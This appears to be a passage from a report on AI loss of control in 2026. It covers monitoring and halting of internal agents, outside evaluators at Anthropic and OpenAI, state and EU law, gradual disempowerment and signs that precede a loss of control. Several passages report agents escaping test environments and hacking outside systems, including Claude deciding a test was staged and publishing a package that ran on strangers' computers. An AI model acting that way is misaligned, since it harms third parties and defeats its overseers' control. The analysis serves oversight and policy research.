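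At OpenAI's scale, 35 seconds is still a long time. If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 more actions before the halt. The company says most of the delay comes from how it stores permission checks, and that it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Deciding to stop an AI agent can take much longer than stopping it. In the September incident, the monitor detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only two and a half hours after that. An instant switch would have shortened those two and a half hours by less than half a per cent. Another change matters more for incidents of that kind. The monitor now stops the job automatically and calls the security staff if it detects that a research model has reached the internet. The remaining weakness is that the monitor can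 fail to flag problematic behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI said that it had patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this.

OpenAI regards the new practices as unfinished. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run of the kind it paused. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard an "aspirational north star".

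### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

An internal group at OpenAI may examine these decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board oversees them. Neither body lets outsiders check what the company says. In October 2026 Anthropic announced one possible remedy, which was to give a team from METR access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to study the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

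Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This reason is believable because the study was about research methods, but the public can't see the redacted evidence and has to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its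 computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division.

Even so, the public learned things it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

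In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with a survey on how people used the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

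Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, that its staff are socially close to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point is the strongest, because METR depends on Anthropic's permission, while a bank cannot take away its supervisor's legal powers. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. But its published criticisms are hard to reconcile with Gyges's broader claim that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

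OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study the inner workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter more here than in most industries because a finding about a model may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

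#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, about a month before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about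 the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. They may overlap, since a company could consider something a leak that an employee considered a proper briefing for an evaluator. If so, the problem is an unclear rule about what staff may tell outsiders. Employees who are unsure what it allows will probably say less, even if OpenAI acted for the reasons it gave.

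### Whether the law covers tools that nobody sells

Laws on dangerous products usually apply once a company puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper identify three problems with applying this approach to AI that stays in-house. The law may not clearly cover the system, the system may change faster than anyone reassesses it, and regulators may not know it exists. The last problem is especially serious for the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Officials could demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

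#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with in-house use more directly. Both define deployment as giving a model to a third party, but they place separate duties on large developers that use advanced models themselves. These companies must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

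New York also requires developers to register, so officials will at least know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they raise concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York act.

Both laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines that word. A model may pass gradually from experiments to daily work without anyone deciding to deploy it. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. For example, it could assess a model in January, retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February, and treat each change as too small to report. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to, one quarterly summary now covers about as much progress as two would have before.

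Neither state gives officials a way to verify the summaries. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and would address the main weakness of the other two laws if auditors can examine the models that developers use only in-house and the records of what those models did.

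#### The research exemption in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment in the EU. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers a model built to study a safety problem, but not a coding agent that speeds up the development of commercial products. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. In their view, this exclusion applies only until someone puts the system to work, inside or outside the company.

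The Act mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market, so the argument that it covers their internal use needs a further step. According to one of its introductory recitals, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is in service. The Act would then cover a coding agent that a developer's staff use every day, although Kwon and Casper call the key boundaries untested.

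Some lawyers disagree, arguing that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Their argument seems strongest for OpenAI's July incident, which happened while the company was testing a model it did not plan to release. It seems weaker for Claude's collection of vote counts, because Claude was doing ordinary work for Anthropic at the time. Location may also matter, since a model that only staff in California use is arguably not in service in the EU.

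Even where the Act applies, regulators learn less about a model that stays in-house. A company must give them a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

The European Commission may soon test these arguments. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting sales has little effect on a model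 that a company never meant to sell, though both companies have other models on the European market.

Britain has chosen a lighter approach. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that risks now emerge during development, before any release. The institute proposed to work with companies on shared technical practices that could later become formal standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

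## The argument that society could lose influence without any AI rebelling

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over society even if no AI model rebels and no company breaks the law. By disempowerment, they mean that people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They presented a version of the paper that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

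Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and consent. In their account, AI can supply much of this, and competition pushes each organisation to switch to it. The resulting changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them. Christiano and Critch had described similar scenarios, but Kulveit and colleagues pay more attention to why institutions serve people.

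In a hypothetical example, a tax authority with 20,000 staff builds its own AI agents to replace them, one department at a time. It first replaces the people who answer the phones, then those who check returns, the investigators, the officials who hear appeals, and finally the analysts who advise ministers on tax rates.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also influence institutions because institutions need them, and that this influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

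A minister who wants to punish a rival with repeated audits needs officials willing to carry them out. Some would refuse, and one might tell a journalist. The tax authority also relies on most taxpayers to declare their income honestly, because it cannot check everyone. The government needs their taxes, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and in work.

Rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or another resource, are the closest thing to a real test of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence that a government tends to be less accountable to its citizens when it needs little from them.

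But law, elections and property rights also constrain institutions. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. A court can order the tax authority to repay someone whose work the country does not need. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so resource income need not ruin institutions that were already sound.

Defenders of the argument reply that laws and elections need people to carry them out. A court order works because officials obey it, and an election counts because soldiers and civil servants accept the result. If AI agents did those jobs, the force of laws and elections would depend largely on who controlled the agents and whether their builders had made them obey the courts. Norway does not test this case because it still relies on human officials and soldiers, and it taxes its workers heavily. The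 need for people is therefore only one of several protections, but the others partly depend on it.

### Replacing workers and taxpayers

Suppose people in the authority's country earn $600 billion a year in wages and companies make $400 billion in profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects $260 billion, 69% of it from wages. AI agents then take over most of the work. Wages fall to $200 billion and profits rise to $1.4 trillion. At the same tax rates, the government now collects $340 billion, but only 18% of it comes from wages.

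The government is richer than before, but a tax revolt by workers would now threaten less than a fifth of its income, down from more than two-thirds. Workers have lost influence to the companies that own the agents.

Machines have displaced workers for more than two centuries without making people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest, especially work that required thought, whereas AI might also learn the tasks that displaced workers move to. This assumes AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all valuable work, which has not happened yet. Even then, people might keep jobs that customers want a human to do, or that are not worth the computing power. But if their wages were a small share of the economy, they would have little economic influence.

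#### How fast it could happen

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the transformation to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference give the example of factory owners, who gained little from electric motors until they reorganised production around them.

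A company must first turn a new AI capability into a usable product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A better model does not remove the delays at those later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models were released. They also cite a survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

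Those figures are now old, and EY's survey suggests that many organisations have since let agents make or approve important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself, which they thought was far off. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has since begun to speed up its own development, though still with human help. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

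Gradual disempowerment can also happen when adoption is slow. A tax authority that takes 30 years to automate its departments still ends up without its 20,000 officials. The delay helps only if people use the time to notice what is happening and change it.

### Competition and the people left in charge

The tax authority might prefer to keep its inspectors. But tax advisers begin using agents to file thousands of aggressive claims a day, more than the inspectors can read, so the authority builds agents that can read them all. A neighbouring country does the same and uses the savings to cut taxes and attract businesses. A finance minister who wanted to keep the inspectors would have to defend their cost every year.

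Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations have good reasons to stay in charge of their tools. A doctor who let a chatbot make the decisions, for example, would risk a malpractice suit and a breach of professional rules. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. They wrote that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 make that look too optimistic, at least for organisations that give agents wide access.

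The public could lose influence even if organisations keep control of their AI agents. Suppose a tax authority replaces thousands of officials with agents that the minister and ten engineers can direct, correct and stop. The authority controls its agents, but taxpayers have lost the protection of officials who might have refused an improper order.

#### Whether power would go to AI or to a few people

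This suggests an outcome in which shareholders or rulers gain the power that everyone else loses. One reader argued for this outcome in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive the profits, and the reader expected this to continue if AI ran the companies. If a government let people starve while it spent the country's wealth on AI, an opposition party could easily campaign against it.

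The reader asked for one simple story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Critch's story of automated companies is an attempt at this, but it depends on strong assumptions about customers and governments. In the same thread, one of the paper's authors agreed with much of the criticism but could still picture serious disempowerment. This author expected the safeguard concerning AI rights to weaken first. If AI systems could own property, for instance, they could keep profits that would otherwise go to shareholders.

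In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the question of whether AI systems would gain power from whether people would then lose it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that most people could lose influence than that everyone would. An ordinary taxpayer might not notice the difference, but the remedies are different. A law against ministers misusing AI agents would help if ministers held the power, but would do little if nobody directed the agents.

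### Whether society would push back

According to Kulveit and colleagues, changes in one part of society make the other parts harder to correct. In the example, the companies that own the agents now pay most of the tax, so the government listens to them more. The companies also fund campaigns against higher taxes on profits. Voters ask AI assistants to explain the proposals, and the same companies own some of those assistants. People who have lost their wages turn to the state for help, but the state depends on them less each year.

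*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar path as a flowchart, which ends with people who have lost their jobs to AI and cannot afford their basic needs. Much of the risk management comes late in the path, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

The most detailed published critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

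Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. A worldwide loss of influence would therefore require very different political systems to fail in similar ways. The "social singularity" of the title is Jedlička's idea that the worst disruption might come before advanced AI does, because people act in anticipation of it.

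There are signs of such resistance in the United States. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

But the historical examples also support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the mills kept using the machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but they had leverage because the studios needed them. Striking would not give workers that leverage if nobody needed their labour, and automated security forces would give a government less reason to fear a revolt. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while people's labour is still needed. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that society would drift passively into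 disempowerment, but weaker reasons to think that people could escape it once it was well advanced.

The cultural part of the argument is also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, voters may be harder to mislead than the example assumes. But they might still lose influence if they got most of their information from AI assistants and nobody checked it.

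### Whether loyal agents would warn people

Several commenters on LessWrong argued that if agents do what their users want, a worried citizen could ask one whether society is heading for trouble and what to do about it. One expected the advice to include new ways for people to coordinate. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, roughly AI that people can correct, would solve the problem. But *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats disempowerment as possible even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power.

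Warnings from AI agents might not prevent this loss of influence, partly because many of the most important agents will work for organisations. The tax authority's agent might warn the minister that taxpayers can no longer challenge their bills effectively, and the minister might be pleased. A taxpayer's own agent could explain the same problem, but the taxpayer could not solve it alone. Each finance minister would still want other countries to rehire their inspectors first.

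People may also not want the warning. The commenter who expected advice on coordination also suggested a more pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that follows the preferences of people who lack wisdom will not make them wiser. If someone prefers not to think about a distant problem, an obedient agent will leave it alone. Developers could build agents that raise the problem anyway and try to make people wiser, but those agents would then influence what people want, which threatens people's control in a different way.

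Agents that give honest warnings would still be valuable, especially where people are losing influence because they do not realise it. People who understand the problem but cannot act because of competition would also need an agreement that binds their rivals.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Dependence alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people depend on electricity grids and can still decide who runs them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. The paper scores present influence separately from the chance of permanent loss, because a society could have little influence now and still be able to recover it.

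If the tax authority keeps 500 officials who can assess a return by hand, and parliament still controls its budget, the authority might be able to rebuild its old departments within a few years. But if nobody remembers how to do the work, and the banks, courts and pension funds all depend on the AI agents' decisions, switching back could halt payments across the country.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to become effectively irreversible because the institutions that might correct it would have changed too. A parliament that wanted to restore the old tax authority might depend on AI agents to draft the law, estimate its cost and explain it to voters. People have often recovered power from governments that ignored them, but those governments needed human soldiers and workers.

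No society has yet gone through this process, so the argument that the loss of influence would be permanent relies on reasoning alone. Even a government that depended heavily on AI might keep some institutions independent of it, and if the AI agents broke down, people could be forced to take over again.

#### Measuring influence before it disappears

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It says researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. Otherwise, a government could see profits rising without knowing how much of the economy AI was running.

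Researchers have begun to measure a smaller version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others, so a company that trained its model on user ratings could make the problem worse.

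*Who's in Charge?* describes teams of people and AI as a link between risky conversations and institutions that no longer need people. If those teams produced work that reflected human values less well, but did it faster or more cheaply, they could displace people working alone. Work that matters to the economy and culture would then drift away from what people value, even though people were still involved in it.

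*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser. In words, it is

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what the person can now expect to achieve with the adviser.

The measure uses the person's original goals to value both amounts. Suppose a taxpayer could once have saved $1,000 by preparing a return alone, but now relies on a poor adviser and saves $700. The index is $300. If a good adviser saves the taxpayer $1,500 instead, the index is −$500, meaning the taxpayer is better off.

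But the second taxpayer may also have forgotten how to prepare a return. The paper therefore separately considers how much people can still achieve through their own choices, which declines as the adviser's influence grows. The same could happen across a whole country, where a survey might find people more satisfied with the tax authority every year even as they lose the ability to manage without its agents.

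### When giving up control may be good

If the tax authority's AI agents made fewer mistakes and treated people more fairly than its officials did, replacing the officials would benefit many taxpayers. People who want to prevent the change need to explain why human control matters even when giving it up produces better results.

In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Nyholm (2022) breaks control into several parts, including whether a thing follows a person's wishes, whether the person understands and can monitor it, and whether they can intervene, change it or stop it. These parts can be split among several people. At the tax authority, engineers may understand the agents while auditors monitor them and only the minister has the authority to stop them.

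Control over machines does not always keep people safe, though safety is usually why they value it. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop on a highway. If the car obeys at once, it may cause a crash.

Nyholm argues that some forms of control, including self-control, also have value in themselves. When an organisation uses AI to pursue its own goals, the AI can be an extension of the organisation's agency, and controlling it is then a kind of organisational self-control. By this standard, an organisation that loses control of its AI has failed in some way even if nobody gets hurt. The idea applies particularly well to self-built tools, because the organisation chose both the goals and the means.

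Nyholm thinks complete control over another person is bad in itself, and applies this to humanlike robots, which could symbolise people even if they have no minds. But considerable control within a limited role is often acceptable. A manager may tell an employee which accounts to check, but not which religion to follow. Organisations rarely need more control than this over their AI agents.

Under Nyholm's distinction, the authority is controlling itself when the minister directs the agents, but it is also exercising power over the people whose taxes the agents assess. The value of organisational self-control therefore cannot justify the whole arrangement. Taxpayers need some control of their own, such as the right to appeal to someone who can overrule the agents.

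### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

By then, AI companies were arguing about the same question in public. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human drivers if statistics show they are safer.

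Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

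Executives at other companies rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, although not all of them welcomed it.

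According to Castro, Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios said it stood by its report.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he called greater autonomy clearly desirable for many such tasks. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

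Castro points out that the companies may disagree less than their public statements suggest. They all sell products that automate more and more work, and all say people should remain in charge. They also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring while the public is hostile to AI.

#### Whether tasks can add up to government

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single decision. An agent that checks the arithmetic on a tax return is completing a task, while one that decides what the rich should pay is helping to govern. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with organisations that delegate many tasks. At a tax authority, one agent might decide which returns look suspicious, another might decide whose debts to forgive, and a third might tell the minister what a higher tax rate would do. Agents would then make most of the decisions that make up tax policy, even though nobody had voted to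 let AI govern.

Resource distribution, as Amodei described it in 2024, is even harder to treat as a task, because deciding what to reward in people is a political choice. He presented the idea only as a possibility and suggested that the rules could come from human values.

Amodei said that companies might need to slow or stop automating tasks where this threatens severe job losses, or where AI develops new models without enough human supervision. Limiting job losses would protect some of the influence that workers have because others need their work. But someone would have to decide when job losses had become severe, and each company would prefer its competitors to slow down first.

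### A handover that people chose but cannot reverse

Suppose the country holds a fair referendum in which a majority votes to let agents set tax rates permanently. The agents' builders then make sure that no later government can switch them off. The voters have used their control over tax policy to give up that control.

This would count as a loss of control under most of the definitions discussed so far. Chin and colleagues require that people be able to change their goals later, which these voters cannot do. Bengio and colleagues ask whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and here it is impossible. Even if the agents set excellent tax rates and never disobeyed anyone, the voters would have no way to correct them.

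People can lose influence even when they give it away on purpose. Their consent matters because it makes the handover very different from a coup, but it does not change what they can do afterwards. The people who voted against the change never consented, and neither did those who were too young to vote or not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The referendum raises the same problem for a whole country.

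However, people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Voters might similarly want to stop a future tyrant from using the tax system against opponents. But Odysseus's crew could untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, while the voters have left nobody who can release them. The voters could get much of the same protection by requiring a large majority to change the agents' instructions, and by keeping enough trained officials to take over if that majority voted to switch the agents off.

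## Whether organisations and governments could notice, stop and repair a loss of control

A country that lets AI agents run its tax system can take the work back only if it has prepared to, for example by keeping trained officials. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably need such preparations eventually, because they expect it to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, access and permissions to cause a serious loss of control once something triggers it. By "serious" they mean damage that is very large and hard to contain.

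### How society could become vulnerable

People could create this situation through ordinary business decisions. Suppose a power company's agent begins by forecasting demand. It does this well, so the company lets it recommend which substations to switch on and off, and later lets it operate the switches. Each step saves money, and competitors are doing the same. After five years nothing has gone wrong, but a fault in the agent could now black out a whole region. An AI system might also create the situation itself by exploiting a security weakness to gain access nobody meant it to have.

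Stix and colleagues accept that narrow permissions reduce the danger today. But they expect economic and strategic competition to gradually weaken these limits, because narrow permissions also make an agent less useful.

Once society is vulnerable, the trigger would be a malfunction, either misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", a fault in a system whose goals are fine. For example, when users asked two early OpenAI models about a rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Developers often learn of such faults only after they occur, so they cannot show in advance that none remain. Stix and colleagues therefore claim that solving the alignment problem would not remove the risk. They add that the risk changes whenever the model, its permissions or its surroundings change, so the outcome of every deployment is uncertain.

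Knight Capital's losses support part of this claim, because a router with no goals of its own caused them. But malfunctions are usually easier to deal with than misalignment. A system with a random fault does not deliberately hide evidence or work around the people trying to stop it, so a stop button is much more likely to work. Such a fault is hard to contain mainly when it does damage faster than people can react, or when the organisation cannot manage without the system. Companies can reduce both problems with existing methods, such as payment caps and manual backups. Stix and colleagues are right that some risk would remain if alignment were solved, but it would probably be smaller and more familiar.

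### What "eventually" depends on

Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. They argue that people should assume a trigger will come eventually unless somebody can guarantee that the chance of one is zero. Whether that follows depends on how the chance changes over time, as some invented figures show.

| Yearly chance of a serious loss of control | Chance of at least one within 10 years | Within 30 years |
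|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every year | 4% | 4% |
| Starts at 2% and grows by half every year | 96% | Practically certain |

If the chance of losing control is 2% every year, the chance of avoiding it for 30 years is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. Given enough time, a loss of control becomes almost certain, although it could take more than a century. If the chance instead starts at 2% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 4% however long society waits, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero. The lack of a guarantee of safety therefore does not show that a disaster will come.

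The yearly chance is roughly the number of AI systems that could cause such a loss, multiplied by each system's chance of causing one. If the number of systems doubles every year, safeguards must halve each system's chance every year to keep the total at 2%. To halve the total in a year, they must cut each system's chance to a quarter of what it was. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than exposure grows. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to expect exposure to grow, but say much less about how quickly safeguards might improve.

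Fatal accidents in commercial aviation became rarer over several decades even as the number of flights rose, largely because airlines and manufacturers investigated crashes and near misses. AI developers could learn from small failures in the same way if they notice them, but not from a permanent failure.

### Noticing that something is wrong

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. An agency lists in advance the signs that would precede a threat, then watches for them. The seven signs for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, acquiring resources without authorisation, gradual drift in behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. For example, researchers trained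 an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and kept going to the right.

The method also includes a scale for deciding how worried to be.

| Level | What people would observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
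| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took no position on the current level. In August the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2. This rating is debatable. In the British case the think tank found deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources together, which seems to meet one of the criteria for Level 3. But the agents were taking part in tests, which could be a reason to choose Level 1. A government that tied emergency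 measures to this scale would first have to settle such disagreements.

The scale also does not measure how well people supervise the AI, because all seven signs describe the AI's behaviour. If the telephone company's managers stop reading the refund agent's logs, the level stays the same. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that the systems may already be widely used by Level 4.

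#### How long it took in 2026

The summer's incidents suggest that well-equipped organisations can take months to notice trouble. In late July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, the earliest from April. In one of them, Claude published a software package that ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. Before publishing it, Claude had described this in its reasoning as "not okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then decided that the environment was staged. Somebody reading that reasoning as it appeared could have stopped the run.

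Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents sooner, with help from its own AI-based defences, but the agents still took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that none of the summer's incidents was monitored in real time, and that a company with weaker defences could have suffered much more damage.

#### Whether firms know which agents they run

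A company cannot monitor an agent that it does not know about. Sharma's impression that few enterprises can count the agents with access to their financial systems is plausible, but there are few good measurements of the problem. Asking managers in a survey whether an agent has "gone rogue" would not settle it, because a manager might say yes after an agent emailed the wrong customer, and a firm that keeps no logs might never have noticed an incident. Security companies that run such surveys also benefit from alarming results. A useful survey would have to define the event and include questions about whether the agent broke a rule it could read and how the firm found out.

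A more practical approach is to keep a register of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Each agent gets its own identity and cryptographic key. The organisation regularly compares the register with the agents that are actually running, and its systems refuse access to any agent that is not listed, so it does not have to find an unknown agent before blocking it. This fails if an employee lends an agent their own login, because the systems will identify the agent as the employee.

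### Stopping it

#### Narrow permissions

The five countries' agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checked these permissions only once, when it installed the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

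The company could instead give the agent a credential that covers one supplier and one purchase and expires when the purchase is complete. The same break-in would then put only one order at risk. The agencies also recommend checking permissions at every request and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. Stix and colleagues suggest listing everything that each kind of access makes possible before granting it. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts can also give itself more computing power. The researchers would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

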